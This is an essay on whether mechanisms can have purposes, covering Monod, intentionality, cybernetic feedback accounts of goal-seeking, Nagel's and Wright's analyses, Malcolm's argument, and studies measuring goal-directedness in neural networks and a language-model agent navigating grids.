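# Can a mechanism have a project? Purpose, meaning and the explanation of goal-directed systems

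## What it would mean for a mechanism to have a project

The shortest way to explain a heart or a thermostat is to say what it achieves. A heart circulates blood, and a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees. Physics and chemistry explain the same events by earlier events and the arrangement of the parts, without mentioning outcomes. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over how these two kinds of explanation are related, and over whether the thing itself has a purpose or people only describe it as having one.

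In the opening chapter of *Chance and Necessity* (1970), the French molecular biologist Jacques Monod described all living beings as "objects endowed with a purpose or project" (quoted in What I Just Read, *Chance and Necessity by Jacques Monod*, 2026). He compared the vertebrate eye with a camera, since both have a lens, a diaphragm and something sensitive to light, and both have the purpose of picking up an image. But Monod also held that science rests on a "postulate of objectivity", according to which nobody can reach true knowledge by interpreting nature in terms of final causes, the ends for which things happen. Biologists therefore have to recognise that organisms pursue purposes while using a method that excludes purposes from explanation. Monod said this was, at least in appearance, a "profound epistemological contradiction", and he considered it the central problem of biology.

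Monod did not always state the postulate in the same way. In the book it is a rule about how to explain things, and a scientist could follow it while believing that purposes exist. But in 1971 he told the New York Times that there is no plan and no intention in the universe (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Jacques Monod*). Taken literally, it means there are no purposes to explain, which makes the clash with biology much worse.

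The puzzle does not require organisms to break physical laws. If someone seeds a sugar solution with the bacterium *E. coli*, billions of highly ordered cells grow in it, but they offset that order by oxidising much of the sugar, so the second law of thermodynamics holds. Monod called the end-directedness of such cells teleonomy, a word he chose to avoid any hint of foresight, and the "teleonomic project" of a living thing is to preserve and multiply its kind. He knew that naming this property did not explain it, as the historian of science Keller (2015) points out in *Doing justice to allosteric regulation*. He explained it by natural selection. Structures that copy themselves almost without error come first, rare accidents then alter the copies, and selection keeps the accidents that help the structure go on reproducing. On this view, purposive organisation is a late product of a process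 that had no purpose.

Keller doubts that order of events. Natural selection needs stable, self-reproducing cells to work on, and copying DNA faithfully depends on enzymes that proofread and repair it, so she thinks some end-directed regulation must have arisen before selection could begin. Monod's phrase covers both bacteria and novelists, but even if he had the history right, it would still be unclear whether a bacterium has a project in the same sense as a novelist does.

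### Mechanisms, goals and functions

A mechanism is a system whose behavior is fully explained by its parts, their arrangement and the physical causes acting on them. For example, the spring and gears of a wind-up clock explain every movement of its hands. This definition leaves open whether a mechanism can have purposes, because ruling them out would settle the question in advance. It also leaves open whether people are mechanisms, which is disputed.

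Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards an end state, the goal, and adjusts when something disturbs it. For example, a commuter walking to the station turns down a side street because of roadworks. The definition refers only to the pattern of behaviour, so applying it requires no theory of what goes on in the commuter's head.

A function is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping sound, but that is not its function, even though doctors find the sound useful. A function sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. Nguyen gives the example of a watch, whose function is to tell the time and which is deficient if it fails to do so. Having a function is different from having a goal, because an ordinary watch has a function but does not adjust towards any end state when something disturbs it.

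The watch's standard comes from the watchmaker, but the source of an organism's standard is harder to identify. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds a distinction in Aristotle and Kant between extrinsic purpose, which a knife has because of its maker or user, and intrinsic purpose, which organisms appear to have through their own growth, survival and reproduction. Several twentieth-century scholars modelled organisms on artifacts and so cast doubt on the distinction. The biologist Ernst Mayr declared in 1974 that the problem of teleology (purposiveness and explanation by ends) was entirely resolved. Nahas thinks the artifact models failed because a goal must belong to an agent.

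### Aboutness, intending and projects

Intentionality is the property of being about something. As Dennett and Haugeland observe in *Intentionality* (1987), a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, adapting a term from medieval logic. He claimed that every mental phenomenon contains something as its object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. He added that no physical phenomenon has this feature, which made intentionality the mark of the mental.

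It is easy to miss how odd a relation aboutness is. Compare it with sitting next to someone. Dennett and Haugeland list three differences:

1. If Jones changes seats, he is the same man in a different chair. A belief that a frog is green cannot change its object and become a belief about a house, because a belief about a house would be another belief.
2. Nobody can sit next to a person who has never existed, but it is perfectly possible to want a two-ton diamond that has never existed.
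3. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler. Someone may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

A person can think about a chair that doesn't exist but can't sit on one, and ordinary physical relations are like sitting in this respect. Brentano concluded from such differences that mental phenomena could not be physical. If he was right, no physical state of a mechanism could by itself be about anything. Dennett and Haugeland report that philosophers don't generally accept his conclusion, but concede that there is no agreed analysis of the relation between a thought and what it is about.

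Content is what a representation presents as the case, and it can be true or false. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" has the content that Napoleon was exiled to Elba, which is true. A historian's belief can have the same content as the printed sentence, even though the belief is a state of a person and the sentence is a row of ink marks.

Intentionality is the directedness of a mental state at an object, and intending to act is only one of the states that have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aimed at its objects like a bow. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred are all directed in this way. Intending has a special part in bringing actions about, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between intentionality and intending only peripheral. A child's fear of a wasp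 is directed at the wasp, but the child may not intend to do anything.

An intention is a commitment to act that guides further planning and conduct. *A theoretical model of projects in motivated behavior* (Coscioni, Paixão and Teixeira, 2023) describes a person who is drawn to two job offers. The person forms an intention, and with it a commitment, only on deciding to take one of them. From then on, the person has reason to look for a flat in that job's city and to stop looking in the other.

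Psychologists have not settled what a project is. Coscioni and colleagues sort earlier definitions into two traditions. Alfred Schutz defined a project as the anticipation of future conduct in imagination, which makes it hard to tell from a plan. Brian Little defined it as an extended set of actions that matter to the person. They object that this gives too little weight to the inner processes behind the actions. Their own definition combines the two, so that a project includes forming and maintaining intentions as well as acting on them, over a short or a long period. Jean-Paul Sartre, whom they follow in part, held that even everyday projects under way, such as "I write" and "I am going to smoke", draw their meaning from something larger, a choice of oneself in the world.

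Monod uses "project" much more broadly than Sartre, since he applies it to bacteria, which plainly make no choice of themselves. The question about mechanisms is worth asking in a sense between the two, where a project is an undertaking extended in time that an agent has adopted, cares about and organises its other aims around. Restoring an old boat over five summers is a project in this sense. The owner saves money for timber, keeps August free and would be sorry to see the hull rot.

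Caring involves a subject, which is the last basic term. A subject is the one for whom things have meaning or matter. When a dentist drills into a tooth, the hole is in the tooth, but the patient is the subject because the patient feels the pain.

### Borrowed meaning

A printed encyclopedia has sentences about Napoleon, Paris and the number 7. On the view Dennett and Haugeland set out, certain ink marks are about Napoleon because of their role in a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. The encyclopedia has derived intentionality, which means that what its sentences are about depends on how people use and interpret them. If nobody had ever used such marks, the same pattern of ink could exist without being about anything.

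The reader seems to be in a different position. She reads the entry and comes to believe that Napoleon was exiled to Elba, and her belief is about Napoleon without anyone having to interpret her. A state has original intentionality if it is about something and doesn't get this aboutness from anyone's interpretation or use. If all derived meaning comes from something else that has meaning, it is natural to suppose that minds are the original source.

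Dennett and Haugeland then suppose that engineers load the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was answering, but the system is still a tool, and people gave it its only goal, answering correctly. A chess computer has a less slavish goal, defeating its opponent, and some of its internal states represent the position on the board. On this line of thought, those states too have only the aboutness that comes with being our tool or toy. Many philosophers have concluded that no artifact could have original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". The examples make the conclusion feel right at each step, but they don't identify what an artifact would have to lack.

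They prefer to reject the supposed contrast by denying that the aboutness of human mental representations is original in any special way. That is contentious. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) reads Dennett as wanting to establish four conclusions in a later essay, including that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. It argues that he establishes none of the four for the contents of thoughts. The two conclusions mentioned here are also awkward to hold together, since the claim that human intentionality is only derived relies on the distinction that the other conclusion denies.

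### Four cases and five questions

Four systems will serve as test cases. They are all goal-directed, at least on the behavioural definition, and they differ in almost everything else.

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a switch and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heating goes off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the departure from the set temperature drives the correction.

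A target-seeking torpedo may steer by sound. When the noise of a ship's engines is stronger on one side, the difference moves the rudder and turns the torpedo toward that side. If the ship changes course, so does the torpedo.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards sugar by alternating straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules. While the concentration is rising, the cell's chemistry makes tumbles rarer, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. No engineer designed the cell, and unlike the torpedo, it uses the sugar it reaches to stay alive.

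Then there is a person who has been writing a book for two years. She gets up early to write and has turned down other work. When the argument of the third chapter failed, she rewrote it. Losing the manuscript would be a disaster for her.

Asking of each whether it "has a project" runs together several questions, which it helps to take in order of how much they demand:

1. Does the system seek an end?
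2. Do its states mean anything, so that they have content that could be true or false?
3. Is that meaning its own, or does it have it only through someone else's use and interpretation?
4. Does the outcome matter to the system?
5. Has it adopted the end, so that it is committed to it and arranges other things around it?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the next. The metal strip would correct the room's temperature in the same way whether or not its bending was about the temperature, so showing that a system seeks an end does not show that anything in it has meaning. Printed sentences have meaning, but on the common view that meaning is not their own. Something can also have meaning of its own without having a stake in the outcome. Coscioni and colleagues mention a meteorologist who expects a sunny day and has no feelings about it. Having a stake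 does not require having resolved to do anything, since warmth matters to a newborn baby who has never resolved to keep warm.

Some philosophers would object to the list itself. If Dennett is right that original and derived intentionality are not really distinct, the third question has no separate answer, and any mechanism whose states mean anything already meets that condition.

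## The feedback account of goal-seeking

Whether a system seeks an end is the least demanding of the five questions. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, tried to answer it from behaviour alone in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They treated any object, living or not, as something with inputs and outputs. An input is an outside event that changes the object, and an output is a change that the object produces in its surroundings. They left out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together because they wanted a vocabulary that covered both a cat chasing a mouse and a torpedo chasing a ship, even though a cat is largely protein and water and a torpedo is largely metal. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

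### Sorting behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own output, as a cat does when it leaps. A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only steers, using energy that stays in the air around it.

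Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, or random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo, this is contact with a ship. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought voluntary action showed that the concept was sound. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They called the purpose of such an act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

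Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object as it acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the old word "teleological" only for behaviour with such feedback. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is over before nerve signals from the eye could alter it. They also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which seems to contradict the example of the frog. Nahas thinks they use "feedback" in two senses. The frog needs a signal from the fly to start its strike, whereas a teleological system uses such signals all the way to the goal.

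The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the cat's chase as first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates one path. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suspected that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

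The torpedo that steers by sound is active, purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive. *E. coli* swimming towards sugar belongs in the same class. A thermostat, which the paper does not mention, nearly fits, but a temperature of twenty degrees is not "another object or event". The woman writing a book predicts a great deal, but the scheme has no category to distinguish her two years of work from a very long chase.

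The definition of purpose mentions an interpreter, but on the next page Rosenblueth and colleagues call some machines "intrinsically purposeful" and give the target-seeking torpedo as an example. They contrast it with a clock, which has a function but no goal, and with a gun, which anyone can fire at random. Read charitably, "intrinsically" means that the link between the ship's noise and the rudder is part of how the torpedo works and would exist even if nobody interpreted it. It can't mean that the torpedo chose its target. An observer can confirm the link by moving the source of the noise and watching the torpedo turn. On this reading, "may be interpreted" was a loose way of referring to a real pattern, but whether that pattern is enough for a purpose remains open.

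### Error, correction and overshoot

A little arithmetic shows how feedback produces the pattern and how it can fail to. Take a thermostat that can both heat and cool. The error e is the set temperature minus the room's temperature, so e = 5 means that the room is five degrees too cold. Suppose that every ten minutes the thermostat changes the room's temperature by k times the current error. The constant k, which engineers call the gain, measures how strongly the device reacts. The error that remains is the old error minus the correction:

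e(next) = e − ke = (1 − k)e

Everything depends on the factor (1 − k).

| Gain k | Factor (1 − k) | Error at each step, in degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | settles smoothly |
| 1 | 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | corrects in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 5, −2.5, 1.25, −0.625 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 5, −6, 7.2, −8.64 | swings more and more widely |

The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means k must lie between 0 and 2. At k = 2.2 the thermostat still corrects in the right direction every time, but it overcorrects, so a room that was five degrees too cold becomes six degrees too warm and then more than seven degrees too cold.

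Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it badly overshoots when the light changes direction, it receives a stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compared this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely the nearer it gets, and the water spills. In a passage that Nahas quotes, Wiener later recalled that when he asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced uncontrollable oscillation of this kind, Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor.

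This led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is some evidence for this, but two systems can swing in the same way for different reasons, and doctors already knew of the tremor when Wiener asked about it. Still, the comparison gave physiologists a definite hypothesis to test, which earlier theories of purpose had rarely done.

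The thermostat with k = 2.2 also shows a weakness in defining a goal as a final condition that the system reaches. It never settles at twenty degrees, so by that definition it does not have the goal of keeping the room at twenty. It would be more natural to say that it has that goal and keeps failing, which the definition of teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled through error allows.

### A clock that stops at midnight

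The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions were far too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so, Taylor pointed out, a static object exhibits behaviour if the things around it move. Because Rosenblueth and colleagues had also left "correlation" undefined, he took it to mean only that two things have some mutual relation.

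This made counterexamples easy to find, and Nahas reports two. Suppose a clock breaks down at midnight on the first of January. It has reached a final condition that is definitely correlated in time with another event, the start of the year, so it should count as purposeful. Or suppose someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop at one number. The unweighted wheel was the original paper's model of a purposeless machine, and it is odd to think that the weight could give it a purpose.

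These examples are a problem for the definition of purposeful behaviour, but not for the narrower class of behaviour under feedback, since no error signal brings the clock to its midnight stop. Taylor's more troubling objection was that nobody can say which result of an inanimate process is its goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A homing torpedo approaches a ship, but it also burns fuel, makes noise and moves water. We pick out the approach as the goal, and it is hard to be sure we would if we did not know what navies want.

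Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year and widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, including the movements of a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel. They kept their method, insisting that a purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from speculation about what is inside the object. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*. They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

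Over the next fifty metres, a car with a human driver and a car steered by a device that follows body heat might behave the same way. But if the man turned round and the driver saw that he was the wrong man, the driver would probably brake, and the device would not. This difference can be important, but it supports their method in one respect, because it shows up in what the car does.

In his rejoinder Taylor gave his own definition, on which behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes, perhaps without being aware of it, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. This rules out the roulette wheel, the compass and the torpedo. It also means that nothing can seek an end unless it has states with content, which merges the first of the five questions with the second. People sometimes use "purpose" in this demanding sense, but we still need a word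 for the difference between a torpedo that turns when its target turns and one that does not.

### Looking for what is not there

The next difficulty concerns the goal itself. Three decades before cybernetics, the American psychologist Edwin Holt had explained purposeful behaviour in much the same way. Nahas describes Holt's example, an imaginary sea creature with one eyespot. When light falls on the eyespot, a fin on the opposite side of the body flaps, and the creature turns. With a second eyespot and fin, each side corrects the other and the creature swims towards the light. Holt considered this behaviour purposeful because it was directed at something in the creature's surroundings.

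Holt's colleague Ralph Barton Perry saw that this could not cover every case. Someone hunting for a pin need not be hunting for any particular pin, and can go on hunting when there is no pin in the room. Perry compared the missing pin to a key that would fit a lock if the key existed. He attributed the search to something inside the searcher, which he called a propensity, but never made clear what a propensity was.

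Israel Scheffler used cases of this kind against the cybernetic account in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). If a goal is a correlation with another object, a search for a missing object has no goal. If purposeful behaviour needs signals from its goal, the search can't be purposeful, because an absent pin sends no signals. A defender can answer that goal-seeking depends on what the system would do. A torpedo running through an empty sea is seeking ships in the sense that it would turn towards one that came within range. This answer works well for torpedoes but helps less with an inventor who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, since no possible circumstance would count as his success.

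Scheffler's second problem is that one piece of behaviour leads to many results. A cat waits by a mousehole and catches a mouse. It ends up holding the mouse, but also further from the fire, and the house has one mouse fewer. Each of these is a final condition in which the cat stands in a definite relation to something else. Most people assume that the cat wanted the mouse, so they would say it was after the mouse. An account that relies only on behaviour can't make that assumption.

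### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel tried to repair the account without bringing in desires. Both considered what would happen across a range of circumstances, rather than looking at a single outcome. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (Simon 1976) lists them among the philosophers who analysed goal-direction in non-teleological terms.

Sommerhoff's central notion, from *Analytical Biology* (1950), was directive correlation. An anti-aircraft gun tracking a plane is an example. The plane's position and speed at one moment affect both where it will be a few seconds later and, through the tracking equipment, where the gun points. If the plane had been further north, the gun would have pointed further north too. For each starting position in a certain range, the two effects match so that the shell hits. A lucky shot lacks this structure, because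 it would have missed if the plane had been anywhere else.

Nagel described a goal-directed system as one whose parts compensate for each other's changes. The water content of human blood, for example, stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys excrete more water when it rises and less when it falls. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and his Dewey Lectures of 1977 he developed what amounts to three conditions:

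- **Persistence.** When something disturbs the system, other changes in it compensate, at least if the disturbance is not too large.
- **Plasticity.** The system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Independence.** The variable that the disturbance changes and the variable that compensates are separate, in that the laws of nature alone do not tie the value of one to the value of the other at a given moment.

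Taylor's clock fails the first condition. If someone nudges it on 30 December, nothing in it compensates so that it still breaks down at midnight on 1 January.

The condition of independence is meant to exclude systems like a marble in a bowl. A marble pushed up the side rolls back, oscillates and comes to rest at the bottom, and it ends up in the same place if it is pushed further or in another direction. This looks like persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone believes that the marble is trying to reach the bottom. Nagel's analysis excludes it because the restoring force is not a separate variable, since the marble's displacement fixes that force, given its weight and the shape of the bowl. Nobody could put the marble three centimetres to the left and give it the force that belongs to one centimetre. With a thermostat, however, the room can be cold while the heater is off, as happens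 if someone cuts a wire.

The repair captures a real difference, but it depends on how we describe the marble. Its position and velocity at any moment are independent, since someone can place it anywhere in the bowl and flick it in any direction. With those variables, a displacement to the left is followed by a velocity to the right that brings the marble back, which begins to look like compensation. It is also unclear what we may change when we test for independence. Flattening the bowl separates displacement from restoring force, just as cutting the thermostat's wire separates temperature from heating. Nagel's defenders need a reason to treat the wire as a removable connection and the bowl's curve as part of the laws and fixed conditions. The obvious reason is that the heater is a distinct part with its own energy supply. That is a sensible distinction, but the three conditions don't include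 it.

Nagel did not think that goal-talk was unique to biology. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he argued that classical mechanics can be put into teleological language by using extremal principles. Such a principle picks out the path of a thrown ball by comparing it with the other paths between the same two points, which makes it sound as if the ball were aiming at the second point. Some philosophers apply the term "goal-directed" broadly. Matthew Tugby counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed and thinks that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be too.

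Scheffler's problem of multiple goals becomes easier to manage, although it does not disappear. A thermostat that keeps a kitchen at twenty degrees also keeps the pipes from freezing. To find out which result it is directed at, we can move the pipes outside. The thermostat still keeps the kitchen at twenty degrees and does nothing for the pipes. But this test fails if two results always occur together, because no change in circumstances will show that the system is directed at one and not the other.

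### Is the goal in the thermostat?

The obvious candidate for a thermostat's internal goal is its dial setting. The setting is a physical state, and turning the dial from twenty to eighteen degrees changes the temperature at which the room settles. A marble in a bowl has no part that someone could adjust to change where it settles without also changing the bowl.

But the temperature a thermostat maintains can differ from the one set on its dial. If the earlier thermostat, with k = 0.5, is in a room that loses one degree through the walls in every interval, the error settles where the correction equals the loss, so 0.5e = 1 and e = 2. With the dial at twenty, the thermostat holds the room at eighteen. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature falls and then returns to eighteen, so eighteen is the goal by the criteria of persistence and plasticity.

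We still have good reason to prefer twenty. On a colder day, when the room loses one and a half degrees per interval, the thermostat holds it at seventeen. Someone who thinks the goal is eighteen will need a new goal for each change in the weather, whereas a goal of twenty, together with the gain and the heat loss, explains every case. So a system's behaviour makes some descriptions of its goal better than others.

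Behaviour does not settle everything. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the sensor stays at twenty while the rest of the room grows cold. The owner will say that the thermostat is failing. One could equally say that it is succeeding at the only thing it ever regulated, which is the temperature of its own sensor. The control theorist William Powers built a whole psychology on this point in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), arguing that feedback systems control what they sense and not what they do. For the owner the goal is a warm room, but this is because the owner lives in the room. (Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.)

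The plausible conclusion is that the thermostat offsets certain disturbances to a certain quantity whether or not anyone describes it as doing so, but that what we call this quantity is partly up to us. We can call it the temperature of the sensor or the warmth of the room, and which is right becomes a factual question only when the two differ.

### Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems

The same problems have returned in artificial intelligence research, where people want to know what a system is trying to do before it does harm. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise, from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), is based on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. On this measure, a system is directed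 at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is doing its best to reach that goal. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other at reaching it, so the measure can't distinguish a determined search from aimless wandering. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing object in mathematical form. His problem of multiple goals also recurs, under the name granularity. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and adding a condition to a description of the goal always yields another candidate. Rajcic and Søgaard, who use the term granularity, also raise a computational problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the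 number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking for goals inside a system could avoid these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that goals are not directly encoded, since many different arrangements of weights can realise the same goal. The experiment gives only limited support for that conclusion. The networks sorted points into two groups and had no feedback from any goal, so on the 1943 account they were not seeking anything. Another kind of classifier might also find a difference where this one did not.

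Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the model someone uses to describe it. They are right about the choice of candidate goals, which the system does not supply. But once an observer has specified a candidate, such as a kitchen at twenty degrees, anyone can check whether the system compensates for disturbances to it. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and we don't usually call it subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that when a phenomenon resists measurement, the problem may be the model.

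Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both approaches. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, square grids to cross. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, up, down, left or right, until it reached a goal square or ran out of moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

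On the smallest grids 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Wall density mattered more, with 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent in the mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. This is roughly what one would look for in a system that has plasticity in Nagel's sense.

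Another set of grids contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. About half of all random moves on an open grid would bring the model closer to any given square, so the second figure is less striking than it looks. But when two equally short routes were available, the model took the one with the useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. On ordinary grids, an observer could not have told whether the model's goal was only to reach the square or also to collect keys on the way. As with the pipes and the kitchen, the circumstances had to change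 to reveal the difference.

To study the model's internal states, they trained a second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the model's position and the goal less than two steps from their true locations on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls. The researchers treated the decoded grid as the model's own rough map and checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. A mouse that runs the wrong way because it is mistaken about where the cheese is may still be seeking the cheese, and a purely behavioural test would miss this.

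The probe could also recover something like a plan. A decoder predicted the model's next move 66.5 per cent of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned about the grid but before it moved, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The decoder predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of cases from activations taken before the reasoning, but guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent.

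It is less certain that the model uses the map. In nearly every condition, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (97.3 per cent against 90.1 per cent on the smallest grids). The researchers attributed this to having reduced a blurred map to a single best guess. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

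A direct test would be to change the map and see whether the behaviour changes too, as one can with a thermostat by turning the dial. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they changed all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or immediately before the answer. They consider the causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour an open problem.

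## Whether a mechanical explanation leaves room for purposes

A torpedo that turns whenever its target turns shows a real pattern, but a real pattern doesn't necessarily explain anything. The rudder moves because the noise is stronger on one side, and an engineer who knows the circuit can predict every turn without mentioning the target. The same problem arises with people. When a man climbs a ladder to the roof, we say he is doing it to get back the hat that the wind blew there. Suppose physiologists could explain each movement of his limbs by the firing of nerve cells. If those firings are enough to produce the movements, it is hard to see what his purpose adds to the explanation.

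### Behaviour that occurs because of what it leads to

Whether the two explanations conflict depends on what a purposive explanation claims. Charles Taylor (1964) gave an influential answer in *The Explanation of Behaviour*, which attacked behaviourism, the programme of explaining conduct by stimulus and response. (He is not the Taylor who criticised the cybernetic definitions.) On his account, to explain behaviour by a goal is to say that it occurs because the goal requires it. A cat walks round a fence because it must do so to reach the mouse behind it. If the fence had a gap, reaching the mouse would require a different movement, and the cat would make that one.

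The later event, catching the mouse, doesn't cause the earlier one, though it can look that way. What the goal requires depends on where the cat, the fence and the mouse are now. The explanation holds even if an owl takes the mouse before the cat can catch it.

"Requires" is too strong, though. If the fence has two gaps, the cat needs neither one in particular. Larry Wright's formula of 1972 avoids this by speaking of tendencies. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, credits the formula to both philosophers and states it in two clauses. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if:

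1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second clause does most of the work. A father's sneezing tends to wake the baby, but he doesn't sneeze because it wakes the baby. The formula needs no cause in the future either, since a tendency exists before anything comes of it, as an aspirin tends to relieve headaches while it is still in the packet. (Wright also gave a separate analysis of function, which concerns why a part is there.)

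The formula has trouble with someone trying to invent a perpetual motion machine. Nothing he does tends to produce one, so his work doesn't satisfy the first clause, yet he is plainly working for the sake of something. We could say instead that he acts because he believes his work will produce the machine. That is surely right about inventors, but it makes the account depend on beliefs, which the cybernetic account was meant to avoid.

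Closing a thermostat's switch tends to warm the room, but it is less clear that the switch closes because of that. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner and changes nothing else. When the room next cools, the metal strip bends, closes the switch and makes the room colder still. The strip responds to the cold, not to the effect of closing the switch. A rat that presses a bar for food will usually give up some time after the food stops coming, but the thermostat will go on cooling a cold room until something breaks. If the thermostat satisfies Wright's second clause at all, that is because someone connected the switch to a heater in order to warm the room.

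### Malcolm's argument

Charles Taylor thought that purposive explanation could not be reduced to a more basic kind of explanation. He argued that part of what we mean by intending to do something is that we do it if nothing interferes, and that no physical law could account for this connection because it is one of meaning. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) used this point to argue that purposes are incompatible with a complete physiological explanation of behavior.

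Malcolm used "mechanism" for a doctrine and not for a kind of system. According to the doctrine, a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every human movement that no outside force produces. Its laws would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and none of them would mention aims or desires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

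1. If the doctrine is true, neural states are sufficient for every movement of the man on the ladder.
2. So he would have made the same movements even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. If wanting the hat had caused the movements, he would not have made them without wanting it.
4. So wanting the hat did not cause them, and the same holds for every desire and intention.
5. But someone who wants something, and believes that a certain act is necessary for it, performs that act unless something interferes. This is true by the meaning of the words.
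6. So desires that never had any effect on behaviour would not be desires. If the doctrine is true, nobody wants, intends or believes anything.

Malcolm defended the fifth step by listing what might interfere. Perhaps there is no ladder, or the man is afraid of heights, or he expects someone to take the ladder away while he is on the roof. If we rule out every such obstacle and he still stays on the ground, he wasn't trying to get his hat back. Neural laws are different. Suppose state q normally raises the right hand. Even if we rule out broken arms and ropes, it is still a matter of fact, not of meaning, that q raises the hand.

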